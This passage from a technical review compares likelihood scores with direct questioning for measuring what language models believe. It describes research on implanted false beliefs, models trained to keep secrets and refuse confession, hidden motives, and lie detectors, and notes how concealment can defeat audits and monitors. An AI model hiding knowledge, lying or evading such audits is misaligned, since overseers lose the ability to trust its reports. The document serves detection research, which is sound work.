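They took 500 cases from each domain and asked nine models, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, 16 questions about each case. The models had to give a probability as a number in one question, choose from five levels of likelihood in two, and make a decision, such as whether to test the patient, in the other thirteen.

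Twelve of the decisions were really four decisions in three different wordings. For example, the instructions might tell the model to act if the probability is above 33%, or that missing a true case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or that acting is a bet that wins two points or loses one. Someone who only cares about the average outcome should act at the same probability in all three versions. For a bet that wins r points or loses one, that probability is

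threshold = 1 / (r + 1)

which gives 33% when r is 2.

Smolin and Wilder then supposed that all 16 answers about a case come from a single hidden number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. For each decision j, they assumed that

log-odds of acting = αⱼ + βⱼ × log-odds of z

where αⱼ reflects how readily the model acts and βⱼ, which has to be positive, reflects how strongly the belief affects the decision. They estimated these constants from one set of cases. For new cases, they inferred z from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

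This worked well for the most capable models, which it would not have done if their answers had little to do with each other. When Smolin and Wilder predicted the decisions from the answers to the probability questions, or the reverse, they ordered about 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, where guessing would get 50%. The predictions remained accurate for wordings and domains that the researchers had not used to estimate the constants. Giving each case a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. The weaker models were much less predictable.

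They also measured how much of this a single question could achieve:

share = (C from the stated probability − 0.5) / (C from all the other answers − 0.5)

where C is the proportion of pairs in the right order. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the full set of answers gives a C of 0.90 and the stated probability alone gives 0.87. The share is then 0.37 / 0.40, or 92.5%. For the best models the real share was over 90%. It was considerably lower for the weak ones.

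The wording of a decision affected the weaker models more. They often acted only at a higher probability when the question described the action as a bet, and this effect largely disappeared in the strongest models. A weak model can therefore have something like a degree of belief but use it poorly when making decisions. Estimating that belief takes many answers, much as a belief score needs many frames.

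Smolin and Wilder tested only answers that the models generated, not likelihood scores, so their results don't show that likelihoods are worse. But the results remove a common reason for using likelihoods, that asking a model is unreliable. If one plain question captures over 90% of what 15 other answers reveal, there isn't much left for a more indirect method to add. A researcher could measure how much a belief score adds by including one for "Does this patient have kidney disease?" as a seventeenth measurement. The score would be worth using if it predicted the decisions better than the stated probability did.

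Another advantage of asking a model is that it can reason before it answers. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case five separate times, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A belief score is usually computed from the anchors before the model has reasoned. For a question like who the werewolf is, it would measure a first impression that the model might abandon after a few sentences of thought.

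These results assume the model is answering sincerely. A model that always pretended to believe something would also give answers that fit a single hidden number. An interpretationist might count a perfect pretence of this kind as a belief, but most pretences aren't perfect, and a developer would want to know about one that could end.

### Implanted beliefs under pressure

Implanted beliefs are useful here because researchers know what they tried to make the model believe. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. The claims ranged from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For each one, the researchers compared three methods: a persuasive system prompt, a technique that edits the weights associated with particular facts, and synthetic document fine-tuning, which trained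 the model on 40,000 invented documents mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

One false claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test whether the model used this claim, the researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakery kitchens and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one. The prompt and the fine-tuning usually did well at making answers fit the false claim, but editing the weights did poorly.

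The researchers then tested whether the models would keep the belief when challenged. They told the model that someone had just trained it on something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. They asked it to find the mistakes in a text that repeated the claim. They also had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while fine-tuned models mostly kept it, except for some of the least plausible claims. The fine-tuned models sometimes tried to persuade the second model that the claim was true. Having a fine-tuned Qwen3-32B reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, made almost no difference.

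A prompted model therefore looks much like a fine-tuned one until somebody challenges it. Even a standard truth probe didn't distinguish them, since it mostly classified the false claims as true after either method. A belief score would probably have the same problem, because it is measured without challenging the model. Researchers could add a challenge by placing the warning about false training before each frame and recording how far the score falls. The control items would need the same warning, in case it also lowers the scores for claims about penicillin.

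Some of the fine-tuned models believed a claim in one setting and not in another. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Likelihood scores would presumably suggest a firm belief if the test sentences were framed like a physics problem, and no belief if they were framed like a fact-check.

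Slocum and colleagues also ran a stricter test on Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 true claims and 20 false ones, then trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, including the implanted ones. They tested each probe on a topic missing from its training data. The probes identified most of the false claims, but not the most plausible ones implanted by fine-tuning. Even a successful probe doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a claim. One of these probes relied partly on how normal a statement seemed, and the invented documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise.

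A test of belief also becomes less informative once someone has trained the model to pass it. Sutradhar and Roger trained Qwen3-8B to believe whatever claim appeared in a special tag in its prompt. On claims it had not seen in training, the model then answered 86% of simple questions as if the claim were true and without mentioning the prompt, up from 9%. It still gave way under push-back more often than a model fine-tuned on the claim itself. Rewarding the model for acting on the claim without naming its source improved its scores further, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that they trust these scores less, because the reward targeted almost the same behaviour that the tests measure. A belief score would become less trustworthy for the same reason if a developer trained on its frames.

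### Scoring six replies to measure an implanted belief

*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* relies almost entirely on likelihoods, and shows both what they can detect and what they cannot settle. The study starts from Beck's cognitive model, a theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy. In this model, a core belief about oneself, such as being incapable, shapes a person's immediate thoughts as well as how they cope, what they notice and how they explain events.

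The researchers trained ten models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on 343 brief reactions to everyday situations. The reactions in each training set all came from the same core belief: being worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the positive opposite of one of these. Hardly any named the belief. To test whether the rest of Beck's pattern followed, they used 96 new situations with six possible replies each, one per belief, and scored the replies by log-likelihood per token.

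The researchers had good evidence that the replies expressed the intended beliefs. Nine clinicians who didn't know the right answers matched 79.5% of the replies to the correct belief; guessing would have matched 16.7%. The researchers also gave a shorter Chinese version to 515 adults. Those whose answers on a standard questionnaire suggested depression chose a negative reply 36.4% of the time, compared with 18.8% for the others.

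The main results come from 60 situations on topics the training had not covered, such as coping and memory. On these, the models chose the reply for the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before training, from a starting average of 16.7%. The change was specific to the trained belief and not just a change of mood. When a model chose a reply with the right tone, positive or negative, it chose the trained belief about half the time, compared with a third if its choices had been split evenly among the three beliefs. The exception was training on "unlovable", which raised choices of "worthless" even more than choices of "unlovable". The clinicians often confused those two beliefs as well.

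The training also affected unrelated tasks. When multiple-choice questions included the option "I don't know", models trained to feel incapable gave it 2.7 to 5.6 times as much probability as models trained to feel capable. This comparison covers only questions that both versions answered correctly without the option. The models weren't just repeating a phrase from the training data, since "I don't know" appeared in only 4 of the 343 reactions for "incapable". Training on the "worthless" reactions, 5 of which contained the phrase, had a smaller effect.

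These behavioural tasks also used likelihoods, though. The models never wrote an answer to the factual questions, so the study doesn't compare likelihoods with behaviour the way Smolin and Wilder compared statements with decisions. Likelihoods and written answers will usually agree on multiple-choice questions. Agreement is much less certain for the replies in the 96 situations, because a model writing its own reply would almost never produce any of the six.

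For Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers also scored every reply after the words "Say something." and subtracted that score from the reply's score in the real situation, the same idea as the PMI correction. The shift fell from about 22 percentage points to 6.1 and was no longer specific to the trained belief. Most of the effect had therefore come from the training making certain replies more likely in any context.

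The researchers suggest that the belief was largely independent of the situation. They may be right, since someone who feels worthless may say so unprompted. But a model that had only learned to favour sentences with a certain tone would produce the same result. The "I don't know" answers are better evidence of a belief than the six replies, because they sound nothing like the training data.

The findings also depended on how the researchers measured the models' responses. On established questionnaires about self-esteem, loneliness and confidence in one's abilities, they first used the probability of each numerical rating. With this method, scores changed most on the scale that matched the trained belief for none of the three pairs of beliefs in Llama 3.1 8B and for one of the three in Qwen3-8B. With a different way of reading likelihoods, which the researchers added afterwards, the matching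 scale changed most for two of the three pairs in both models.

Simply describing the belief in the prompt also changed which replies all ten models chose, and it reproduced the effects on behaviour in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. Slocum and colleagues found that models often stop affirming a prompted claim when somebody challenges it. The first-person study did not test how its models respond to contrary evidence, so we can't tell from the six replies whether the training gave a model a lasting belief about itself or a role to play.

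### Which method to use

Likelihoods are usually the best choice for a base model, which may not answer questions at all. The evidence that likelihoods work better than asking the model comes mostly from small or old models. A few solved examples in the prompt may help with frames that ask a question.

Asking a capable assistant what it believes is better than measuring likelihoods, provided it has no reason to mislead. A stated probability, ideally given after some reasoning and averaged over a few attempts, predicts the model's decisions well. Likelihoods are still useful when a researcher needs to test thousands of items with little compute or detect a change too small to show up in a few answers. However, the developers of many of the strongest models don't let outsiders see the probabilities. Hu and Levy noted that OpenAI removed this kind of access for one of its models two days before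 a conference accepted their paper.

In *AgentHabit*, neither a model's answers about its own behaviour nor its likelihoods reliably revealed its habits, so a researcher who wants to know how a model behaves has to observe it while it works.

Asking a model once is not enough if it may have a reason to mislead. Scoring the assistant's answer doesn't solve the problem, because a model trained to give a false answer will also score that answer as likely. Tasks like the bakery estimate are more promising, since they depend on the belief without mentioning it, and a model has to notice the connection to hide the belief. Researchers can combine these tasks with direct challenges and probes, but they can only find out how well the combinations work by testing them on models they have trained to conceal something.

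## Tests on models known to be hiding something

If a belief score suggests that an ordinary model secretly knows something, researchers can't check, because they have no list of its secrets. They therefore put a secret into a model themselves and compare methods by how often each one leads them to guess it correctly.

### Three models with secrets

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while refusing to reveal it.

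The first model, Taboo, plays a guessing game in which it gives hints about a secret word ("gold", "moon" or "flag", depending on the version) but never says it. The word doesn't appear in the model's training data, so the model had to infer it from hints, such as that pirates and Olympic athletes would chase gold.

The second model, User Gender, has one version that treats the user as a woman and another that treats the user as a man. When a user asks how much iron to eat, the female version recommends 18 mg a day and the male version 8 mg. When a user asks "What is my gender?", both versions reply that they can't determine that.

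The third, Secret Side Constraint, receives a question followed by an instruction in Base64, which encodes text as letters and digits. The model follows the instruction, perhaps by answering in the style of a telegram, but won't reveal what the instruction means.

The researchers then tested that the models use their secrets. They asked Taboo for a hint about any word and checked whether the hint pointed to the secret one. They gave User Gender 400 questions with two possible answers, one right for women and the other for men, and they gave the third model 20 coded instructions that were not in its training data. All three did clearly better than the models they started from, and about as well as those models did with the secret written in the prompt. This is good evidence that the models have the information, because the information changes what they do.

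### Which methods recovered the secrets

Cywiński and colleagues compared methods by having a smaller language model, the auditor, guess each secret. The auditor saw one question, the secret-keeper's answer, and whatever the method being tested had extracted. In the harder of two tests, the questions were direct requests for the secret, which the secret-keeper usually refused.

Two of the methods use only the model's output. In prefilling, the researcher writes the start of the assistant's reply, such as "My secret is:", and takes the most probable continuation. In user persona sampling, the researcher writes the start of the user's next message, such as "My gender is:", and has the model finish it.

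The other two methods in the table use the model's activations. The logit lens takes activations from a middle layer and applies the model's last step, which turns them into a score for every token. This shows which words the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. A sparse autoencoder splits the activations into features that people or other models can describe in words.

| What the auditor saw | Taboo | Coded instruction | User Gender |
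|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer only | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| With the logit lens | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
| With sparse autoencoder descriptions | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |
| With a prefilled reply | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| With a prefilled user message | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

The figures for Taboo and User Gender are percentages of correct guesses. Random guessing would get the user's gender right half the time. The figures for the coded instruction are ratings out of 100 for how close the best of five guesses came.

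Prefilling is the method closest to a belief score. "The gender I've concluded for you is:" serves as the frame, with "male" and "female" as anchors, but the researchers took the most probable continuation instead of comparing two probabilities. Prefilling worked on these models because they had learned to refuse, and a refusal is unlikely once the reply has started to give an answer. A score taken from the assistant's answer should reproduce whatever the assistant has learned to say, so a model that had learned to say "male" when it had concluded "female" would probably be much harder to catch this way.

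Success depended heavily on the wording of the prefix, as it does for belief frames. Cywiński and colleagues tried ten prefixes for User Gender on a separate set of questions, and success ranged from 44.6% to 88.0%. Five of the ten were within six percentage points of guessing. Some of these may have failed only because the cut-off was in the wrong place. If a prefix made "male" the more probable answer in both the male and the female version of the model, it would be right half the time, even if "female" was far more probable in one version than in the other. The researchers could pick the best prefix because they knew the answers, which someone investigating an ordinary model would not.

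Prefilling worked poorly on Taboo for a different reason. With the prefix, the model rarely refused, but it usually gave a wrong word, such as "secret". When the researchers combined the prefix with a request for the word in another language, the model revealed the secret far more often. They suspect that training had suppressed the English word but not the concept. If so, a belief score with "gold" as an anchor would have been very low, even though the model constantly hints at gold.

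What the model is asked during a measurement also matters. When users asked Taboo for a hint, the logit lens raised the auditor's success from 42% to 84%. Logit lens output from the original model, which had no secret, lowered it to 19%. When users demanded the word, the logit lens hardly helped, perhaps because a model can refuse without retrieving the secret. A later method, *Activation Oracles*, trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. It beat all earlier methods on two of three secret-keeping tests.

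### How the secret got there

A planted secret may be easier to find than one that a model picked up in ordinary training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the ease of finding a secret depends on how it was planted. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to play PRISM-4, the invented model in Nutter and colleagues' documents, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Half of the models learned the behaviour from documents describing it and half from conversations showing it. The researchers then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods.

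A language model acting as an investigator had ten guesses at each model's behaviour. Averaged over the tools it could use, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and then been through the stricter training against confessing. The logit lens helped little on any group.

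The best tool gave the model many openings written by another model and had it continue them as plain text, outside the chat format. This raised overall success to 58.0%, from 35.5% for an agent that could only chat, but no tool added more than about two percentage points on the hardest group. Nutter et al. and Slocum et al. also trained their models on invented documents, so methods that work on those models may do worse on models that learned in other ways.

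Prefilling seems to work even when researchers haven't planted the secret. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) used Qwen3 models, whose developer's training makes them conceal facts they have learned about sensitive topics. Prefilling was again among the most effective methods, along with putting solved examples in the prompt and training the models further for honesty.

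### Comparing a model before and after training

Someone who also has the model from before the secret training can compare the two versions directly. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, run both on the same ordinary text and look for tokens that the training made more likely. They use logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. For a token v after a text x, the change is

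Δ(v, x) = logit of v after training − logit of v before training

Converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same amount from every token at a given position, so ranking tokens by Δ gives the same order as ranking them by the change in log-probability.

At each position, the researchers list the 100 tokens with the largest Δ. They count how often each token appears on these lists, typically over the first 30 positions of 1,000 web texts, and report the most frequent ones. If training raises a token's probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the token may well be listed, although the model will still almost never write it. The method can therefore find changes that would not show up in sampled answers.

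The most demanding test of Diff Mining used a copy of a model from an auditing game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. Its makers had trained it on 52 false claims about what reward models prefer (reward models are programs that score a chatbot's answers during training), and then trained it to hide these biases. In such games, some teams of human investigators failed even after tens of hours. A single run of Diff Mining on ordinary web text found tokens tied to at least a third of the 52 biases. "Chocolate" was among the 100 tokens that rose most at 12.5% of positions, and one of the biases is that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate. "Kotlin", a programming language that features in another bias, was among the top 100 at 14.9% of positions.

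Other texts brought out other biases. Multilingual text brought up colour words, which match a bias about answers in Spanish, and mathematics problems brought up "odds", which matches a bias about how to write probabilities.

The figure of a third probably overstates what an investigator would learn, because Kocher and colleagues could see the list of biases when they matched tokens to it. They count "math" as a hit because one bias is that reward models give higher scores to answers that reassure users that mathematics can be difficult, but few people who saw only the word "math" would guess that. They also don't report how many of the 52 biases an arbitrary list of technical words would match.

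The tokens show what the training was about, which may differ from what the model came to believe. A model trained on essays arguing against chocolate in recipes would probably also have "chocolate" on its list. On a version of Taboo with the secret word "smile", the method found "selfies" and "photos", so the suppressed word was again harder to detect than related words.

### Scoring a motive

The methods above directly examine the model that is hiding something. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) presents a method that needs only that model's ordinary answers. A hand-written sentence describes an assistant's motive, and a separate base model scores the answers. For a belief score, by contrast, a researcher writes the possible answers and the model under test scores them.

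1. Amram gave Olmo 3 7B Instruct, a post-trained model, a system prompt about having "a secret desire to inflict harm upon the user". The prompt added that the situation offered no opportunity for this, so the model should act helpful, harmless and honest. The model then answered 300 everyday dilemmas, such as what to do when a cashier gives too much change. A second set of answers came from the same model without the prompt.
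2. Filters removed every answer with words like "harm" or "secret", and every answer that a judge model found harmful or unlike an ordinary assistant's reply.
3. Amram wrote two headers, each introducing a series of dialogues with an AI assistant. One described an assistant that secretly wants to harm the user but has no opportunity. The other said only that the assistant reads messages and replies.
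4. The base version of Olmo scored each answer twice, once after each header, with the user's question in between.

For an answer x to a question q, with headers A and B, the log-likelihood ratio is

Λ(x) = log P(x | header A, q) − log P(x | header B, q)

The evidence from k answers is the sum of their ratios:

Λ(x₁) + Λ(x₂) + … + Λ(xₖ)

The method needs no labelled examples. Both terms score the same text, as in Hongler and colleagues' true/false comparison, so differences in wording between two anchors can't affect the result.

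Two answers show how faint the signal is. Amram asked two models how to deal with someone who did little work on a group assignment. One was secretly harmful, and he had prompted the other to secretly want to be the user's closest friend, which was the motive header B described in this comparison. The harmful model suggested talking to the person privately and finding a fair solution. The ratio was +0.7, so this answer was about twice as likely under the harmful header. The friendly model suggested raising the problem politely with the team, and the ratio was −1.4. Amram found it very hard to see any secret motive in answers like these.

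### How well the base model did

Amram compared the base model with prompted classifiers, which were post-trained models given the two system prompts and one answer and asked which assistant wrote it. A classifier's score was the difference between the log-probabilities of "A" and "B", averaged over both orders of the prompts and summed over the answers. As in Song and colleagues' tests of grammar, both methods use likelihoods, but only the base model is used to score the text itself.

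The comparisons also included models told to love owls, eagles or trains. Earlier work on "subliminal learning" found that a model told to love owls can pass this preference on through sequences of numbers. The table shows AUCs.

| Comparison | Base model, 1 answer | Base model, 30 answers | Olmo as classifier, 30 answers | GPT-4.1 as classifier, 30 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret harm or no prompt, text | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
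| Owls or trains, numbers | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Owls or eagles, numbers | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Owls or eagles, text | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.53 |

On secret harm against secret friendship, the base model reached 0.88 and the better classifier 0.64.

A single answer reveals little, but small signals add up. If the ratios are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the AUC for k answers should be

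AUCₖ = Φ(√k × Φ⁻¹(AUC₁))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Starting from 0.62, this gives 0.95 for 30 answers, very close to the 0.94 that Amram measured.

The classifier result of 0.36 is below chance but probably doesn't mean much. When Amram shuffled the labels on the base model's scores, the middle 90% of AUCs for 30 answers covered a range about 0.3 wide around 0.5. In another comparison, between owl-loving and unprompted number sequences, the two classifiers scored 0.02 and 0.21. An AUC of 0.02 means the classifier separated the two groups almost perfectly but with the labels reversed.

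In a harder test, the base model chose among six possible prompts: none, secret harm, secret friendship, a secret love of owls, an open love of owls and a love of trains. Given 30 answers, it was right 56% of the time, compared with 17% by chance. The classifiers did no better than chance, largely because they chose "no prompt" for most answers. Correcting for such biases raised their accuracy only to 17% and 23%, so a misplaced cut-off doesn't explain their failure. Amram had to leave out any header describing a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, because the base model scored that header as the best fit for every post-trained model's answers.

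These are strong results for such a simple method. But the comparison uses GPT-4.1, which came out in April 2025, and Amram didn't try any of the much stronger models available by late 2026 as classifiers.

### Generic headers, rewording and calibration

An investigator will rarely know the exact motive to describe, so Amram also tried a header about an unspecified "hidden intention". It separated the secretly harmful answers from the unprompted ones as well as the specific header did, with an AUC of 0.95. But it also separated the owl-loving answers from the unprompted ones, with an AUC of 1.00, even though the owl prompt contains nothing about hiding. In a direct comparison of the two prompted groups under this header, the base model almost always scored the owl-loving answers as more like those of an assistant with a hidden intention. Amram concludes that the generic header mostly detects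 whether a model had a system prompt.

Specific headers did better on this point. Headers about animals barely distinguished the secret-harm prompt from no prompt, and only the matching pair of headers correctly distinguished the secret-harm prompt from the secret-friendship prompt.

Rewording the system prompts lowered the AUC more than rewording the headers did. When Amram reworded the owl and train headers in three ways and rescored the same answers, the AUC for 30 answers stayed between 0.87 and 1.00. It fell to between 0.59 and 0.77 under the original headers when Olmo wrote new answers after being told that owls fascinated it, or just that the owl was its favourite animal. Amram didn't repeat the rewording test for the specific wish to harm.

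The size of the ratio is misleading too. If it were a true log-likelihood ratio, and the two motives were equally likely beforehand, the probability of motive A would be 1 / (1 + e^−Λ). To check this, Amram fitted

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(aΛ + b))

to answers whose source was known. A calibrated score would give a = 1 and b = 0. For single answers, a ranged from 0.11 to 0.75, so the ratios overstated the evidence. For sums of 30 answers on secret harm against no prompt, a was 0.19 and b was −2.13.

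Suppose the 30 log ratios add up to 10. Taken literally, that sum means the odds are about 22,000 to 1 that the assistant secretly wants to harm the user. The corrected log-odds are 0.19 × 10 − 2.13 = −0.23, which is a probability of 44%. The scores rank the two groups well, but the cut-off above which the harmful motive is more likely should be about 11, not 0.

An investigator can estimate the correction by giving the suspect model each motive as a system prompt and scoring its answers. This worked well in Amram's tests, where the prompted model had also written the answers. Corrections from another model family or another pair of motives were generally wrong.

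The most serious limit is that every motive came from a system prompt. A motive acquired in training might leave a different trace, and describing that motive in a prompt might not reproduce it. Amram cites Lamerton and Roger (2026), whose tests of a model's outputs largely failed to find a narrow secret loyalty that came from training.

### Knowledge, or a trace in the text?

The experiment doesn't establish Amram's claim that the model contains information its assistant persona isn't aware of. Amram bases the claim on the fact that Olmo's base version could tell the answers apart and the assistant couldn't. But that assistant was a fresh copy that had never been given the secret prompt, so it only failed to recognise a motive in another copy's answers. The copy that wrote the answers had the motive stated in its prompt, and the comparison doesn't test whether it would have admitted the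 motive.

The base model has learned how texts tend to continue after a description of a secretly harmful assistant. Amram takes the result as support for the view that post-training selects a character the base model had already learned from its training text. That would explain why a base model can pick up the signal, but the explanation concerns what the base model has learned about such characters.

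A model from a different developer can also detect the signal from the text of the answers alone. The base version of Qwen2.5 separated the secretly harmful Olmo answers from the unprompted ones with an AUC of 0.82. The post-trained Qwen model reached only 0.61, even when it was given the exact system prompts before the answers.

Another experiment suggests that an instruction can leave a detectable trace in models that never received it. Amram trained new copies of Olmo on the filtered answers and sampled from them without any system prompt. The base model still separated the copies trained on secretly harmful answers from the others with an AUC of 0.94. But those copies were no more harmful than the others on questions where doing harm would have been easy. This isn't conclusive, because the original model with the harmful prompt also behaved normally on those questions, but the simplest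 explanation is that the copies had learned a style.

A trace can also point away from the secret. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave seven models a secret word, told them not to hint at it and had them write short stories. A second copy of each model then read two stories and had to pick the one whose writer had been given a particular word. For five of the models, the second copy was right 64% to 79% of the time, although the secret word never appeared in the stories.

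The researchers then told the models to avoid anything that could be associated with the word. Accuracy fell below 50% for all seven, to 8.8% for GPT-5.4, although DeepSeek V3.2's 47.5% was too close to 50% to rule out chance. The stories were so unlike the secret word that the guesser chose the other word. For example, a model hiding "patience" wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives off at high speed. Similarly, a model trying hard to hide a harmful motive might write answers that look especially unlikely under a header describing that motive, and an investigator would take the negative ratio as a good sign.

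When Holtzman and West asked for short jokes, Claude Opus 4.6 told the same one about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words, and guessers did no better than chance. Amram's method could likewise miss information that a model has if the model gives stock answers.

For User Gender, the evidence that the model knows the secret is that it picks the right answer to hundreds of questions that depend on it. Amram's secretly harmful model showed no comparable behaviour that depended on its motive, and a high ratio could also mean that the model had only picked up a way of writing. An investigator who finds a high ratio still has to test the model that wrote the answers, for example with prefilled replies or with tasks where the motive would change its behaviour.

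## When the evidence supports saying that a model knows but says otherwise

In an invented example, a pharmacy's website uses a language model to answer customers' questions. A researcher tests the same model with the frame "Is this painkiller safe or unsafe? It is", naming a specific drug, and "unsafe" gets 80% of the anchor probability. A customer then asks the pharmacy's assistant whether the drug is safe, and the assistant says yes. The researcher could make any of four claims about the model, each stronger than the last.

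| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model contains the information | Something computed from its activations or probabilities identifies the truth in new cases, better than the text alone would allow |
| It ranks the true answer first | Its own probabilities favour the true answer over the alternatives, in several wordings |
| It knows the answer but fails to give it | It uses the information elsewhere, and still has it when it gives the wrong answer |
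| It withholds the answer in order to mislead | The wrong answer depends on whether misleading somebody would serve a purpose |

The 80% score is evidence that the model ranks the true answer first. But a low score wouldn't rule out concealment, because training a model to hide something can also lower the probability of the words that would reveal it.

### The argument for the stronger claims

The argument that the model is hiding the danger has five premises:

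1. The score follows the truth of the claim, and not its wording or plausibility.
2. The process that produces the model's answers can use the information behind the score.
3. The model's answer contradicts that information in the same context.
4. No simpler explanation fits.
5. The contradiction appears when the model has a reason to mislead and disappears when it doesn't.

Premises 1 to 4 support the claim that the model knows the answer but fails to give it. The claim that it withholds the answer in order to mislead needs premise 5 as well.

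### Does the score follow the truth?

"Safe" and "unsafe" are poor anchors because nearly every drug is unsafe for somebody. The score might reflect the risk to people with liver disease while the assistant's answer was about healthy adults, in which case the two wouldn't conflict. The researcher needs a more precise claim, such as that the painkiller can cause liver failure at the dose on the label. Suppose this claim is true and "yes" gets 80% when the frame is a question about it.

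The researcher then scores 20 other painkillers, half of which can cause liver failure. If "yes" averages 75% for the harmless ones, the 80% mostly shows that people who ask this question usually have a reason to worry. If the harmless drugs average 15% and the harmful ones 85%, the score distinguishes the two groups even though they are about equally plausible as causes of liver failure.

The researcher should also ask the negated question. Villuri and colleagues did this with the small model that answered YES to every logic question. It still mostly answered YES to the negated versions, and its accuracy fell to 38%. A model that answers this way would agree both that the painkiller can cause liver failure and that it can't.

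### Can the model use the information?

The most direct test is to give the model a task that depends on the information without asking for it. In a new conversation, the researcher asks the model to choose a painkiller for a patient with liver disease, or to list the blood tests that someone taking the drug should have. If the model avoids the drug and recommends liver tests, the information affects its answers in more than one frame.

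Researchers can also change the model and see whether it then answers correctly. In *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026), a version of Llama was told to lie when answering 100 questions. It gave the correct answer 32% of the time before researchers edited selected weights and 92% of the time afterward. A random edit of the same size hardly reduced its false claims. The researchers designed the edit without using any of the 100 questions, so it is unlikely to have taught the model the answers. Evidently, the model could have answered most of the questions correctly before the edit.

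That experiment shows what a model could have said, but not that the model represented its answer as false when it gave it.

### Does the contradiction occur in one context?

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false in the context where it makes the statement. Some earlier work counted a model as lying if it held the contrary belief in any context.

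The difference matters because a prompt can change what a model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini kept to this identity so firmly that they think the prompt changed its belief about itself. The instruction "Pretend you are Qwen" didn't have the same effect. In the pharmacy case, the system prompt might say that a new trial has cleared the painkiller. The assistant may then believe the pharmacy, and a score that the researcher computed without that prompt wouldn't show that the assistant is contradicting its own belief.

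The researcher should therefore measure the belief with the pharmacy's prompt in place. Scoring the assistant's reply won't help, because that score reflects what the assistant is about to say. The researcher could instead compare the reply with a form that the assistant fills in for the pharmacist. If the assistant tells the customer that the drug can't harm the liver but requests a liver test on the form, its action contradicts its answer within one conversation.

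Cooney and colleagues trained models that contradict themselves in a similar way. One reasons that the user is female, then translates the user's sentence into French with feminine word endings. If the user asks whether it thinks they are male or female, it again reasons that the user is female but replies that it has no information about that. The researchers made 13 such models from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen, because they found little evidence that most earlier models with implanted secrets held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. For example, the female version of the User Gender model by Cywiński and colleagues treated the user as a man in 23% of new situations.

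They then tested four lie detectors, one of which uses likelihoods. For that one, they asked the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after its statement, recorded the margin between "yes" and "no" on each, and trained a classifier on the 50 margins. The table shows each detector's median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers it identifies correctly. Guessing gives 0.50.

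| Detector | Models with a prompt to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihoods on unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Probe trained on true and false facts | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe trained on answers to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The fourth detector, a language model that reads the suspect model's reasoning, reached 0.82 on the models trained to lie. But Cooney and colleagues had kept only training examples whose reasoning revealed the belief, so the comparison favours this detector. The likelihood detector also did little better than guessing when they put the secret about the user's gender in a prompt instead of training it in, so training alone doesn't explain its failure. It seems to have learned to recognise only some kinds of lie.

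To prove that a model is lying, researchers need to know what it believes, which already requires a kind of lie detector. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge this circularity, which limits their tests to lies that some method has already detected.

### Simpler explanations in early models

When a probe on a model's activations gives the right answer and the model's output gives the wrong one, one possible interpretation is that the model knows the right answer but says otherwise. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) tested this interpretation on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J in *Cognitive Dissonance*. Both models are now obsolete, but the analysis applies to any model.

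One of their questions was "Is Sting a police officer?" A model gave "yes" a probability of 0.70 and "no" a probability of 0.20, while a probe gave "yes" only a 10% chance of being correct. Liu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of disagreement:

- In confabulation, the model is confident and wrong, and the probe is unsure. The probe may get more answers right only because its confidence is better calibrated.
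- In heterogeneity, the model and the probe do well on different questions.
- In what they call "deception", the probe is confident and right while the model is confident and wrong.

Only the last kind looks like a case of a model knowing one thing and saying another. To find out how common it was, they used three datasets: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions that people had typed into a search engine), SciQ (science exam questions) and CREAK (true and false factual claims). They compared each model's answers, which they call queries, with a linear probe's answers, and also tried a weighted average of the two. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with a dash where the average did not improve on the probe.

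| Collection | Model | Query | Probe | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT-2 XL | 61.8 | 62.9 | – |
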